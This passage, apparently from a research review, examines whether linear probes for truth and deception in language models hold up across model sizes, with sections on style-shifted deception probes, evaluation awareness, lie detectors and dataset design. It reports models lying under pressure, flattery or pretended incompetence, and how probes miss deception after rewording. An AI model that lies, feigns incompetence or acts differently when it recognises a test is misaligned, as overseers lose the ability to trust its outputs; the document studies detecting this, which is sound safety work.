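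So the 70B model probably does differ from the smaller ones in how well probes work on altered text, at least relative to its own answers. It may still understand the text. For P(True), the model is asked a question after six worked examples, while the probes use only the last token of a bare statement. The 70B model may evaluate an oddly written statement only when asked about it. Alternatively, the probes may need more training examples because its activation vectors are longer, or the information may be in its middle layers, which Haller and colleagues skipped.

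The evidence for a trend across model sizes is much weaker than the evidence that the 70B model differs. Haller and colleagues left out the 1B model because its original score was low, but that reason seems to apply only to P(True). With the 1B model included, the neural network's slope on True-False flattens from 1B to 3B, stays level to 8B and then steepens sharply.

MMLU is the main exception. Its slope steepens with each increase in model size, from −0.47 at 1B to −5.30 at 70B, but the 70B result has a standard error of 1.54 and differs from the 8B result by only about twice the combined error. On True-False the difference is about three times the combined error.

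The other model families provide little further evidence. In OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, the slope on True-False was −0.68 at 7B and −0.62 at 13B. In Gemma 3, it was −0.07 at 4B and −0.17 at 12B, a difference about as large as its error. Neither comparison reaches the size at which Llama changed. Reporting the fall in AUROC for each alteration at each model size would be a simple improvement and wouldn't require perplexity.

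### Deception probes in eight writing styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested fixed probes on the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. In the main experiment, each model answered factual questions under instructions either to be honest or to give false answers. Kumar saved the last token's activation after each answer and trained a logistic regression probe to tell which kind of instruction the model had received.

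On neutral text, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then applied the same probes to text in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The mean AUROC was 0.759 at 4B but 0.485 at 27B, according to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes.

These two means should be treated as provisional, because the paper's abstract describes an "inverse scaling pattern" but doesn't give them. The summary gives no means for the 1B and 12B models, so the size of the decline is based only on the 4B and 27B models. The probes on these are also at very different depths, layer 33 of 34 at 4B and layer 27 of 62 at 27B.

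A mean of 0.485 could result from the probe being at chance in every style, or from it working well in some styles and getting the answers backwards in others. In the second case, the activations would still separate honest from deceptive answers in each style, but the probe's direction would be wrong for some styles. The scores for individual styles would show which explanation is right.

Kumar also trained probes on neutral text plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. This test is harder than retraining a probe for each style because one direction has to work on styles absent from its training data. The 27B activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained only on neutral text had missed the part that carries over between styles.

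Part of the explanation may be that neutral training text does not determine which direction the probe learns. When many different combinations of features give an AUROC of 1.000, training does not favor the ones that still work after a change of style. If a cue accompanies the instruction to lie only in neutral text, the probe can rely on that cue without losing any accuracy. Varied styles make the cue unreliable, so the probe has to use other features.

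Kumar concludes that the reversal is an artefact of narrow training data and not a genuine effect of scale. The role of narrow data is well supported, but ruling out an effect of scale goes too far. The training data was equally narrow for both models, but the larger one's probe apparently lost much more. Narrow data may do more harm in larger models, perhaps because they represent more features that happen to distinguish the training examples. That would be an effect of scale on the probes, even if the models themselves lose no information.

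Kumar also argues that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the deception signal is not the largest source of variation in the activations. A probe restricted to the one direction in which the activations vary most reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while using the top five directions gave scores above 0.90 at every model size. However, an ordinary linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, and it was nearly perfect on the same data. Failed transfer between different kinds of deception is better evidence against one universal direction.

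### Other tests of fixed probes

A smaller set of models shows a similar collapse, with no clear effect of size. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether a probe could identify which version had produced a given activation.

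On the original TruthfulQA questions, AUROC was above 0.999 for all five. Zolfaghari then paraphrased 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59:

| Model | AUROC across the three kinds of paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.54–0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three training runs) | 0.55–0.57 |
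| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52–0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 |

With so few questions, the standard error is at least about 0.04, so these differences are too small to rank the models. The collapse is puzzling because, in four of the five models, the same kind of probe scored above 0.99 on MMLU, whose questions are unrelated to those in TruthfulQA. Zolfaghari suggests that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions, but a probe tied to that wording should have failed on MMLU too. The paraphrase test may have changed something besides the wording.

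These probes detect the effects of a particular kind of training. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models still represented the correct answers, so we can infer little from the result about how models encode factual truth.

Deception probes aren't always less reliable on larger models. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover used a mass-mean direction to detect deception that models produced without being told to lie. AUROC was 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 for Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, and 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B. The decline from 12B to 27B is much smaller than the collapse in Kumar's test, although Glover compared answers within the same scenario and didn't change the style. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that training with lie detectors left less undetected deception in larger Llama models, up to 405B, but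 that mismatched detector training data led to many more false alarms.

### Instructed deception and factual truth

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes the usual approach to deception detection as training a truth probe to find outputs that the model internally represents as false. Kumar's probes were instead trained on labels based on the instructions rather than the truth of the answers.

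The labels themselves show that this matters. By Kumar's estimate, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, since models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Suppose that a share e of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, and that all the answers labelled honest were correct too. A perfect detector of false answers would rank an honest–deceptive pair correctly whenever the deceptive answer was false, and would have to guess otherwise. Its AUROC would be

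(1 − e) + e/2 = 1 − e/2.

For e between 0.29 and 0.41, a perfect detector of false answers would score between 0.80 and 0.86 with those labels. The actual probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have relied on the instruction or on the model's response to it.

An instruction to lie also changes the activations that a truth probe reads. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B could predict whether the model would answer "true" or "false" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instructions shifted the activations substantially, mostly in early to middle layers, while honest and neutral ones produced similar activations. A probe can therefore accurately predict the answer a model gives under an instruction without tracking whether the statement is true.

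### Would more varied training repair the Llama probes?

Kumar repaired the probes that failed in Gemma 3 by adding other styles to their training data, which had included none. That remedy doesn't resolve the Llama finding, because Haller and colleagues had already trained their probes on the altered statements and AUROC still fell. A mismatch between neutral training text and altered test text therefore can't be the cause of that drop.

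The alterations also differ in how legible they leave the text. A Shakespearean answer can still be read, but several typing errors can make a city's name unrecognisable. Some of the fall in AUROC may reflect information missing from the text, although the 70B model's answers suggest that it could still judge many of the statements.

More varied training might still help in another way, by giving the probe more examples. Haller and colleagues trained a separate probe on each version of a dataset. Training one probe on all the versions would provide up to 12 times as many examples, though they would express the same facts. The experimenter would have to keep every version of a test statement out of the training data, so that the probe is not tested on facts it was trained on.

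If the pooled probe recovered at 70B, the original probe probably failed because it had too few examples. If it didn't, the case for a real change in the activations would be stronger. If a fixed probe failed on the same statements where the pooled one worked, that would indicate a problem with the fixed probe's direction, as in Gemma 3.

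## Can the choice of layer, token or probe create these patterns?

Most truth probes read one layer at one token. That choice can suit one model size better than another and so create a false plateau or reversal, especially when the probe is tested on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. In the most detailed measurements on plain facts, however, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reading only the last layer hurts results most for small models and so exaggerates the benefit of size. Reading only the last token has the same effect when labels are plentiful.

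### Truth goes through stages inside a model

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative city statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 but handled negated ones only from the middle layers. True and false sums separated later. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation sums scored only about 0.65 on held-out sums, but the separation was clear by layer 25. Counting over longer lists of cities, one of the harder tasks, also became readable in later layers.

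No single layer suits all these tasks, and the usual ways of choosing one don't solve the problem. Choosing by score on held-out city statements would allow any layer from 4 onwards, including those where the probe fails on negation. The measure of separation that Bao and colleagues used to choose a layer peaked at different layers for different tasks.

*Truth is Universal* offers a geometric account of the failure on negation. Bürger and colleagues describe an activation as, roughly,

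x = μ + τ(t_G + p·t_P),

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G carries truth whatever the polarity, while t_P flips with polarity. They play the roles of truth and association in the earlier algebra, so a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards when t_P is the stronger of the two.

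Bürger and colleagues used this account to build a probe that estimates t_G from both affirmative and negated statements. It detected 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, while logistic regression detected 79%. They concede that t_G may be a mixture of other features.

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions, t_G and t_P, at every layer. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. That picture can still be right for layer 12, but the same model can appear to have an inverted, a two-dimensional or a general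 truth encoding, depending on the layer.

### How a layer rule can create a reversal

Suppose a 32-layer model gets negation backwards until layer 10 and handles it well from layer 16. A larger, 80-layer model from the same family ends up with an equally good encoding. The table shows what a researcher would find under three made-up assumptions about the larger model.

| Stages in the larger model | Layer read | Smaller model | Larger model | Apparent effect of size |
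|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same fractions of depth | Layer 20 in both | works | backwards | reversal |
| General encoding only from 60% of depth | Halfway in both | works | near chance | reversal |
| At the same layer numbers | 30% of depth in both | backwards | works | improvement |

A milder version of the first two cases is enough to produce a false plateau. The larger model has a better encoding, but the probe reads from too early a layer to detect the improvement. Reading at a fixed fraction of depth is safer than using a fixed layer number, but it still assumes that the stages scale with depth.

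For plain facts, this assumption holds fairly well in Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei trained a last-token probe with 100,000 labels at every layer of all seven sizes:

| Size | Layers | Best layer | Share of depth | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
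| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

A probe at 70% of depth would be close to the best layer at most sizes. A probe at the last layer would exaggerate the gain from 0.5B to 72B by 0.066 in AUROC, because the smallest model's AUROC drops much more there. Layer 16 would be a good choice for the 0.5B model, but it is only a fifth of the way through the 72B model. The best layers here come from a test on new kinds of affirmative fact, and those for negation or arithmetic may shift more with size.

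Choosing the best score across all layers introduces a different bias, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. If all layers were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best of 32 scores would be about 2.1 standard errors too high and the best of 80 about 2.4. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference is smaller.

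*Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which compares how models of different sizes encode the characters in words, checked the effect of layer choice. The preliminary runs probed every fourth layer and kept the best score, which favoured deeper models. The final version probed twelve evenly spaced layers in each model and chose among them using data separate from the test set. Keeping the best test score instead would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and the inflation did not consistently grow with depth. This is too small to create a large trend, but it could matter among the biggest models, where doubling the size may add only 0.01.

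The number of layers doesn't seem to explain Wu and Wei's trend. Their models include three pairs with the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B. On all six tasks, the last-token probe made fewer errors on the larger model of each pair, about 40% fewer on average.

### Where in the sentence to read

Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to choose which token to read. They gave a model two labelled examples followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied activations from that run into the first, one token and layer at a time. If a copied activation pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE, it carried information that the model used.

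Marks and Tegmark found that, in the 70B model, information about the whole claim collects at the end of statements about cities but not at the end of translations. But their probes read the final punctuation mark at every model size, so they may understate the largest model's truth encoding for translations.

The choice of token can't reduce accuracy much for plain translations, since probes trained on both kinds of number comparison still classified more than 95% of the translations correctly at 70B. Patching shows which activations the model uses to answer, but a probe can also read truth from activations the model doesn't use. The loss could be larger for harder statements, and nobody has published a comparison of token positions for the 70B model. Token position might also contribute to the unexplained failure of some mass-mean probes at that size.

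In Qwen2.5, probing only the last token underestimates truth encoding more in small models than in large ones, at least with enough labels. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. The table shows the change in AUROC from using the second probe instead of the first.

| Training labels | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.028 | −0.057 | −0.065 |
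| 10,000 | +0.046 | +0.040 | +0.025 |

With 10,000 labels, using the last token exaggerates the improvement from 1.5B to 32B by 0.021. With 100 labels, the more flexible probe has too little data and does worse at every size, most of all at 32B.

CC++, which reads all tokens and all layers, shows the same pattern. With a million labels, it beat the last-token probe by 0.08 at 0.5B but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. Ordinary probes therefore improve with size partly because truth becomes readable in one place, while smaller models spread more of the information over other tokens and layers.

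The prompt also matters. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two prompts gave nearly perpendicular truth directions in the early and middle layers. Adding the question sometimes helped probes transfer to other kinds of statements. A probe trained on two-operation sums did poorly on simple city statements without the question, but averaged 0.96 when both the training and test statements included it.

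The closing "Answer" seems to be essential, because when Poulis and colleagues removed it and kept the question, the truth directions were close to those for bare statements. This suggests a test of whether Llama 70B evaluates oddly written statements only when asked about them. If it does, probes at the "Answer" position should stay more accurate when the statements are reworded.

### Wider activations and small datasets

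Larger models usually have wider activations. In Qwen2.5, the width rises from 896 numbers in the 0.5B model to 8,192 in the 72B model. The extra coordinates give a linear probe more ways to fit its training data, even if they carry no information about truth.

A theorem by Thomas Cover says how many ways. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates it for N points in d dimensions. If the points are in general position, the number of true/false labellings that a linear probe without a constant can fit perfectly is

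C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

When the number of statements N is no larger than the number of activation dimensions d, a linear probe can fit all 2^N possible labellings if the activations are in general position. In this case, general position means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, so N equations in d unknown weights always have a solution. Marks and Tegmark's negated translation dataset has 354 statements, so a probe on 8,192 dimensions can fit any labelling of it, including a random one.

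Real activations may not meet this condition. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that data confined to a low-dimensional structure usually violate it, so fewer labellings are separable. Activations from sentences built on one template could come close to having such a structure. Small differences between activations are enough to satisfy the condition, but a probe may then need very large weights to fit arbitrary labels.

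Beyond d points, the share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate falls, reaching one half at N = 2d. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that in the limit of large d, 2d is the most points a linear classifier can separate. Training accuracy therefore can't be used to compare model sizes. If 1,980 statements, the size of each number-comparison dataset, were given random labels, then by Cover's formula a probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B's 896 dimensions would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting them all, while a probe on the 72B model's 8,192 dimensions would always succeed.

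Held-out scores don't reward this kind of fit, but width can still affect them. Suppose that true and false activations have means a distance δ apart and noise with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A mass-mean probe trained on n statements, half of them true, estimates each coordinate of the truth direction with an error variance of 4/n. These errors add up over d coordinates, so the held-out separation is about

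d′ = δ² / √(δ² + 4d/n).

The table gives the resulting AUROC for δ = 3. The truth signal is the same in every cell, and 283 is 80% of 354.

| Training statements | Width 896 | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If probes are trained on the same small number of examples at every model size, the increase in width alone could produce a steep apparent reversal even when truth encoding stays constant. But real noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the width. The truth signal may also get stronger as models grow.

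Wu and Wei's measurements suggest that these factors outweigh the disadvantage of wider activations. Their last-token probe needed about 1,800 labels at 0.5B to get halfway from chance to its best score, but only about 15 at 72B. The models with the widest activations needed the fewest examples. This makes it less likely that Llama 70B's probes failed on reworded text only because its activations are wider, although reworded text may require more examples than Wu and Wei's clean statements.

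### Regularisation and the type of probe

Regularisation limits overfitting by adding a penalty, usually λ|w|², to the training error. The same λ can have different effects in different models. If one model's activations are twice as large in every coordinate, weights half the size produce the same scores and incur a quarter of the penalty. Using one λ for all model sizes may therefore mean comparing a tightly constrained probe with a loosely constrained one. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance removes most of this difference, and choosing λ separately for each model on validation data corrects for the rest.

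The effect of using a single truth axis instead of a fully trained linear probe can also depend on model size. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that the gap between the two widens with the share of facts that a model cannot produce. Smaller models usually know fewer facts, so a single axis could make them look worse than a full probe would.

Nonlinear probes seem to make little difference for plain facts. Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe with a small neural network on 13 base models. With a million labels, AUROC changed by −0.001 on average, with a spread of about 0.01. A plateau on such data would therefore probably not come from larger models encoding truth nonlinearly.

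### A power law that more model sizes broke

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, shows how these choices can affect a claim about scale. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows as a power law in model size. They built mean-difference probes from 203 pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts, applied them to another dataset, and used the best-performing layer for each model.

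Most of their families had only one or two sizes, and they left out Qwen, whose scores did not rise with size, citing signs of contamination. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used much the same method on six sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2:

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 33% |
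| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 30% |

As model size increased, scores rose, fell and partly recovered in Qwen2.5, and fell throughout in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of a score is about 0.025, so Qwen2.5's drop from 3B to 7B is probably real, but its difference between 14B and 32B could be due to chance. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none.

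Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. But the best layer may instead have shifted because the best probe in the larger models relies on vocabulary. Manek reads the input to each layer and counts layers from 1, so a depth of 2% in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B would be the input to the first layer. The activations there are token vectors that no layer has processed, so a probe can pick up which words a prompt contains but not whether the model recognises a test.

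By contrast, Wu and Wei found that the best layer for truth in the same Qwen2.5 family stayed between 64% and 80% of the model's depth at every size. A shift like Manek's is therefore not a general property of larger models.

Chaudhary and colleagues' scoring method would cause more trouble for truth probes. They plotted the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.9. A truth probe that gets negated statements backwards would then look like one that generalises well. Steady improvement could also look like a collapse and a recovery. If AUROC on negated statements rose from 0.05 in a small model to 0.50 in a medium one and 0.95 in a large one, the plotted score would fall from 0.45 to 0 and then return to 0.45.

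### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison across sizes can rule out most of these artefacts with a few controls:

- **Layers:** Publish the score at every layer. For the headline number, consider the same number of evenly spaced layers in each model. Choose among them on a kind of statement that is in neither the training nor the test data, so that the choice rewards transfer without using the test set. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, takes a related precaution, using truth directions fitted to 128 separate arithmetic statements and checked layer by layer before applying them to logic puzzles.
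- **Tokens and prompts:** Use the same prompts at every size, with and without a question. Compare the last token with a probe that can draw on several positions.
- **Labels:** Train on several sample sizes and check whether the score is still rising. A gap between models that closes as labels are added reflects how easily a probe finds the truth direction, not how much information is there.
- **Width:** Rescale the activations and tune the penalty for each model. Include pairs with equal width where they exist, such as Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B, which both have 5,120 dimensions.
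- **Scores:** Keep the sign of AUROC, test every model on the same statements, and repeat the training with different random samples to measure the noise.
- **Sizes:** Use at least four sizes per family, including two or more above the size where the plateau or reversal seems to begin.

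## What datasets would measure the trend in frontier models?

Differences between models are harder to detect on an easy dataset, even when the layer, token and probe are chosen fairly. A gain of 0.3 in separation (d′) raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82 when d′ starts at 1, but only from 0.983 to 0.990 when it starts at 3. If each model is tested on its own sample of 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, the first gain is about 4.3 standard errors and the second only 1.9. Detecting the second as reliably as the first would take about five times as many statements. A mid-sized model should therefore have an AUROC of perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 on a good test for frontier models.

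A dataset of obscure facts would leave room for scores to improve, but larger models would score better on it partly because they have learned more of those facts.

### Separating knowledge from encoding

Take a true and a false version of each fact, and count how often a probe scores the true one higher. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts, and the probe gets a share A of those pairs right and guesses on the rest. Its score is then

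kA + (1 − k)/2.

With A at 0.95, raising k from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.77 to 0.86. If k stayed at 0.6, a perfect encoding (A = 1) would lift the score only to 0.80. On this dataset, learning that many more facts adds three times as much to the score as perfecting the encoding.

Researchers can correct for differences in what models know in several ways, which can give contradictory answers. For example, a smaller model might know 60 of 100 facts, and a larger model those 60 plus another 20. On the shared 60, the probe scores 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.95 for the larger one, so the encoding of those facts has improved. On the 20 facts that only the larger model knows, its probe scores 0.75, because the model knows them less firmly. Both probes perform at chance on facts their model doesn't know.

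| Facts tested | Smaller model | Larger model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.74 | 0.82 | +0.08 |
| Those each model knows | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80 per model, chosen so that each knows 75% | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| The 60 both know | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The same two models show a large gain, a plateau, a slight reversal or the correct gain, depending only on which facts the experimenter keeps.

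The second row describes a common practice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on trivia questions and kept only the questions each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This ensures that a model told to lie knows the right answer, but it gives the larger model a harder test when comparing sizes.

Filtering by correct answers also discards facts that a model encodes but fails to output. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured this in three models by comparing scores computed from internal signals with scores based on outputs. It reports that in 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If that share changes with model size, the filter will distort the trend, but three models are too few to know whether the share changes.

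Matching difficulty, as in the third row, replaces easy facts with hard ones as models grow. It also selects some questions that a model got right by guessing during the matching, and the model will do worse on those later.

The last row is the safest option because every model gets the same statements and knows all of them. But facts known to a small model tend to be easy, which brings back the ceiling effect. To avoid this, researchers can keep the facts easy but make the task harder, for example by testing whether a probe transfers to negated, compound or reworded statements.

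### Labelling by belief

Another remedy is to label each statement by what the model believes. A model that has learned a wrong date may encode that date as true, and factual labels will then mark a probe wrong for reading the encoding correctly. If a model is wrong about 10% of the facts, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly scores at most 0.90 on true–false pairs.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists the use of factual labels as one of three flawed assumptions in earlier probing work. Its example is the false statement that Bissau is in Congo. A person can label the statement by checking a map, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no knowledge of its location to encode.

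To label by belief, the experimenter first has to establish what the model believes, usually from its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each MMLU question ten times under neutral conditions and kept it only if the model chose the same letter every time. They then gave the model a hint towards a different answer and counted its response as a falsehood if it followed the hint. After further filtering, 197 to 601 questions remained per model.

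Ten identical answers are good evidence of a belief but not proof, since a model that always picks C when unsure would also give them. Shuffling the options between attempts would reveal this bias.

More seriously, belief labels taken from answers make it hard to tell a truth probe from an answer probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, which it calls perfect aliasing, where the true answer and the answer the prompt calls for are the same on every training example. A probe trained with truth labels then receives exactly the same data as one trained with answer labels. Only test items where the two answers differ can show which one the probe has learned to track.

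Results from probes trained on plain facts are similarly ambiguous. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that these probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, especially on plausible falsehoods that people in an earlier era accepted.

For comparing models of different sizes, factual labels are better than belief labels, provided all the models demonstrably know the facts. Truth and belief then agree, and the labels are the same for every model. Belief labels are worth adding to study misconceptions, where a model's beliefs disagree with the facts.

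### Statements built from benchmarks

Existing benchmarks are the easiest source of harder statements. Joining a multiple-choice question to its correct option gives a true statement, and joining it to a wrong option gives a false one. Haller and colleagues did this with MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on the unaltered versions of their four datasets ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, so at least one of them leaves plenty of room to improve on an 8B model's score. AUROC on MMLU was higher when they kept only the questions the model had answered correctly, as one would expect if missing knowledge explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

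Frontier models now answer most MMLU questions correctly, so the dataset can supply facts from dozens of subjects that all large models know. TruthfulQA is best kept as a separate test because it is one of the few datasets that distinguish true claims from commonly repeated ones. Both have been public for years, so models may have seen the questions with their answers.

Newer expert-level benchmarks leave more room for improvement, but one drawback is their small size. GPQA, which is widely used, has 448 graduate-level science questions. With one true and one false statement per question, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03.

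They also tend to need reasoning. A model that solves a physics problem by writing two pages of steps may encode nothing about the answer's truth when given only the statement. Letting it reason first changes the test, because the probe can then pick up the conclusion from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning before reading the activations in their main belief experiment. When they left it in, every AUROC rose on the two families they checked.

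Finally, experts' answer keys contain errors. Cooney and colleagues had a model check WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong key, 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having no right answer. Spot checks by hand found a similar rate. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong, and the experimenter makes each false statement from one of the other three options at random. Then 20% of the "true" statements are false and about 7% of the "false" ones are true. A perfect probe would score

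1 − (0.20 + 0.07)/2 ≈ 0.87.

WMDP may be unusually bad, but nobody should use a specialist benchmark for this purpose before checking a sample of its keys.

### Harder tasks with the same facts

Graded tasks raise the difficulty without requiring new knowledge. The city-counting statements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* are the best existing example, although longer lists also made the sentences longer. To keep the length constant, every statement could contain the same six cities and make a claim about only the first, the first two or all six. The experimenter would also need to ask each model for the count, without letting it reason in writing, to distinguish poor counting from poor encoding.

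Another advantage of arithmetic is that a program can generate unlimited statements and label them without error, so no model can have memorised the test. But the false answers need to be chosen carefully. In the same paper, Poulis and colleagues made them by shifting the right answer up or down by 1 to 10. Eighteen of those twenty shifts change the last digit, so a model that checked only the last digit of a sum would catch 90% of the false answers. Shifting by 10 or 20 would prevent this, though a model could still catch the larger errors by roughly estimating the answer.

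Statements from more advanced mathematics can have equally reliable labels if a proof checker has verified either the statement or its negation. The statements should be new variations, because famous theorems would mostly test memory. Such a dataset is better suited to testing reasoning than to measuring truth encoding in general, since higher scores in larger models might only mean that those models can do more computation in a single forward pass.

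### Statements whose truth is unknown

Testing a probe on statements the model can't evaluate shows how the probe behaves when there is no truth signal to detect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, each with true, false and "neither" statements. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

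The study tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes, even when allowed to abstain, often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. A probe trained on three classes (true, false and invented) did much better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites, which suggests that recognising a truth and recognising a falsehood are partly separate.

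A larger model might be better at recognising falsehoods but no better at recognising truths, and a single true-versus-false score would combine the two abilities. Comparing each class with the "neither" statements would show which one improved.

Invented names have a weakness, since a model can detect that "Staakess" is unfamiliar without processing the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using events from after a model's training as a more natural substitute. These events would also be a useful control, because last month's football results can't be in the training data, so a probe should score 0.5 on true and false versions of them. A higher score would mean that the probe is detecting plausibility. The events have to postdate the training of every model in the comparison, or the newest models will have been trained on some of the answers.

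Unsettled questions, such as disputed historical claims and open conjectures, are less useful. A probe can score them, but without agreed labels nobody can tell whether a larger model's scores are better.

### Lies that models produce themselves

For safety, the most relevant falsehoods are those a model states while encoding the opposite. They are also the hardest to label.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt, introduces 12 settings that lead models to lie, including role-play, flattery and pretended incompetence. The researchers, from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the training programme MATS, first asked a model neutrally what it believed, then asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. This gave them about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

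They then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. A high score on one kind of lie is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another. But these detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes on activations, so the result doesn't show that truth encoding is equally fragmented.

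The data also illustrate why models' own lies are a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes. A GPT-5 judge that reviewed the candidate lies with full information changed about a quarter of the labels. The rate of lying also varied between models with no consistent relation to size. OpenAI's gpt-oss lied in 25.6% of cases at 20B and 41.7% at 120B, while the larger of two Qwen3 models lied slightly less than the smaller. Each model's detector would therefore be tested on a different mix of lies.

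Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers both lies that a prompt asks for and lies that a model was trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that two established kinds of detector, one using activations and one using answer probabilities, scored near chance on it in many settings. But they also audited a subset built from Llama-3.3-70B's answers to WMDP questions. Their checking model's labels differed from the benchmark's for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every difference were an error in the benchmark, a perfect detector would score only about 0.77.

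Politically censored topics are a more natural source of falsehoods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests lie detectors on the answers of Chinese models that deny or distort facts about these topics. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 of its questions and found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer such falsehoods, which leaves the fewest examples for the largest models, the ones of most interest here.

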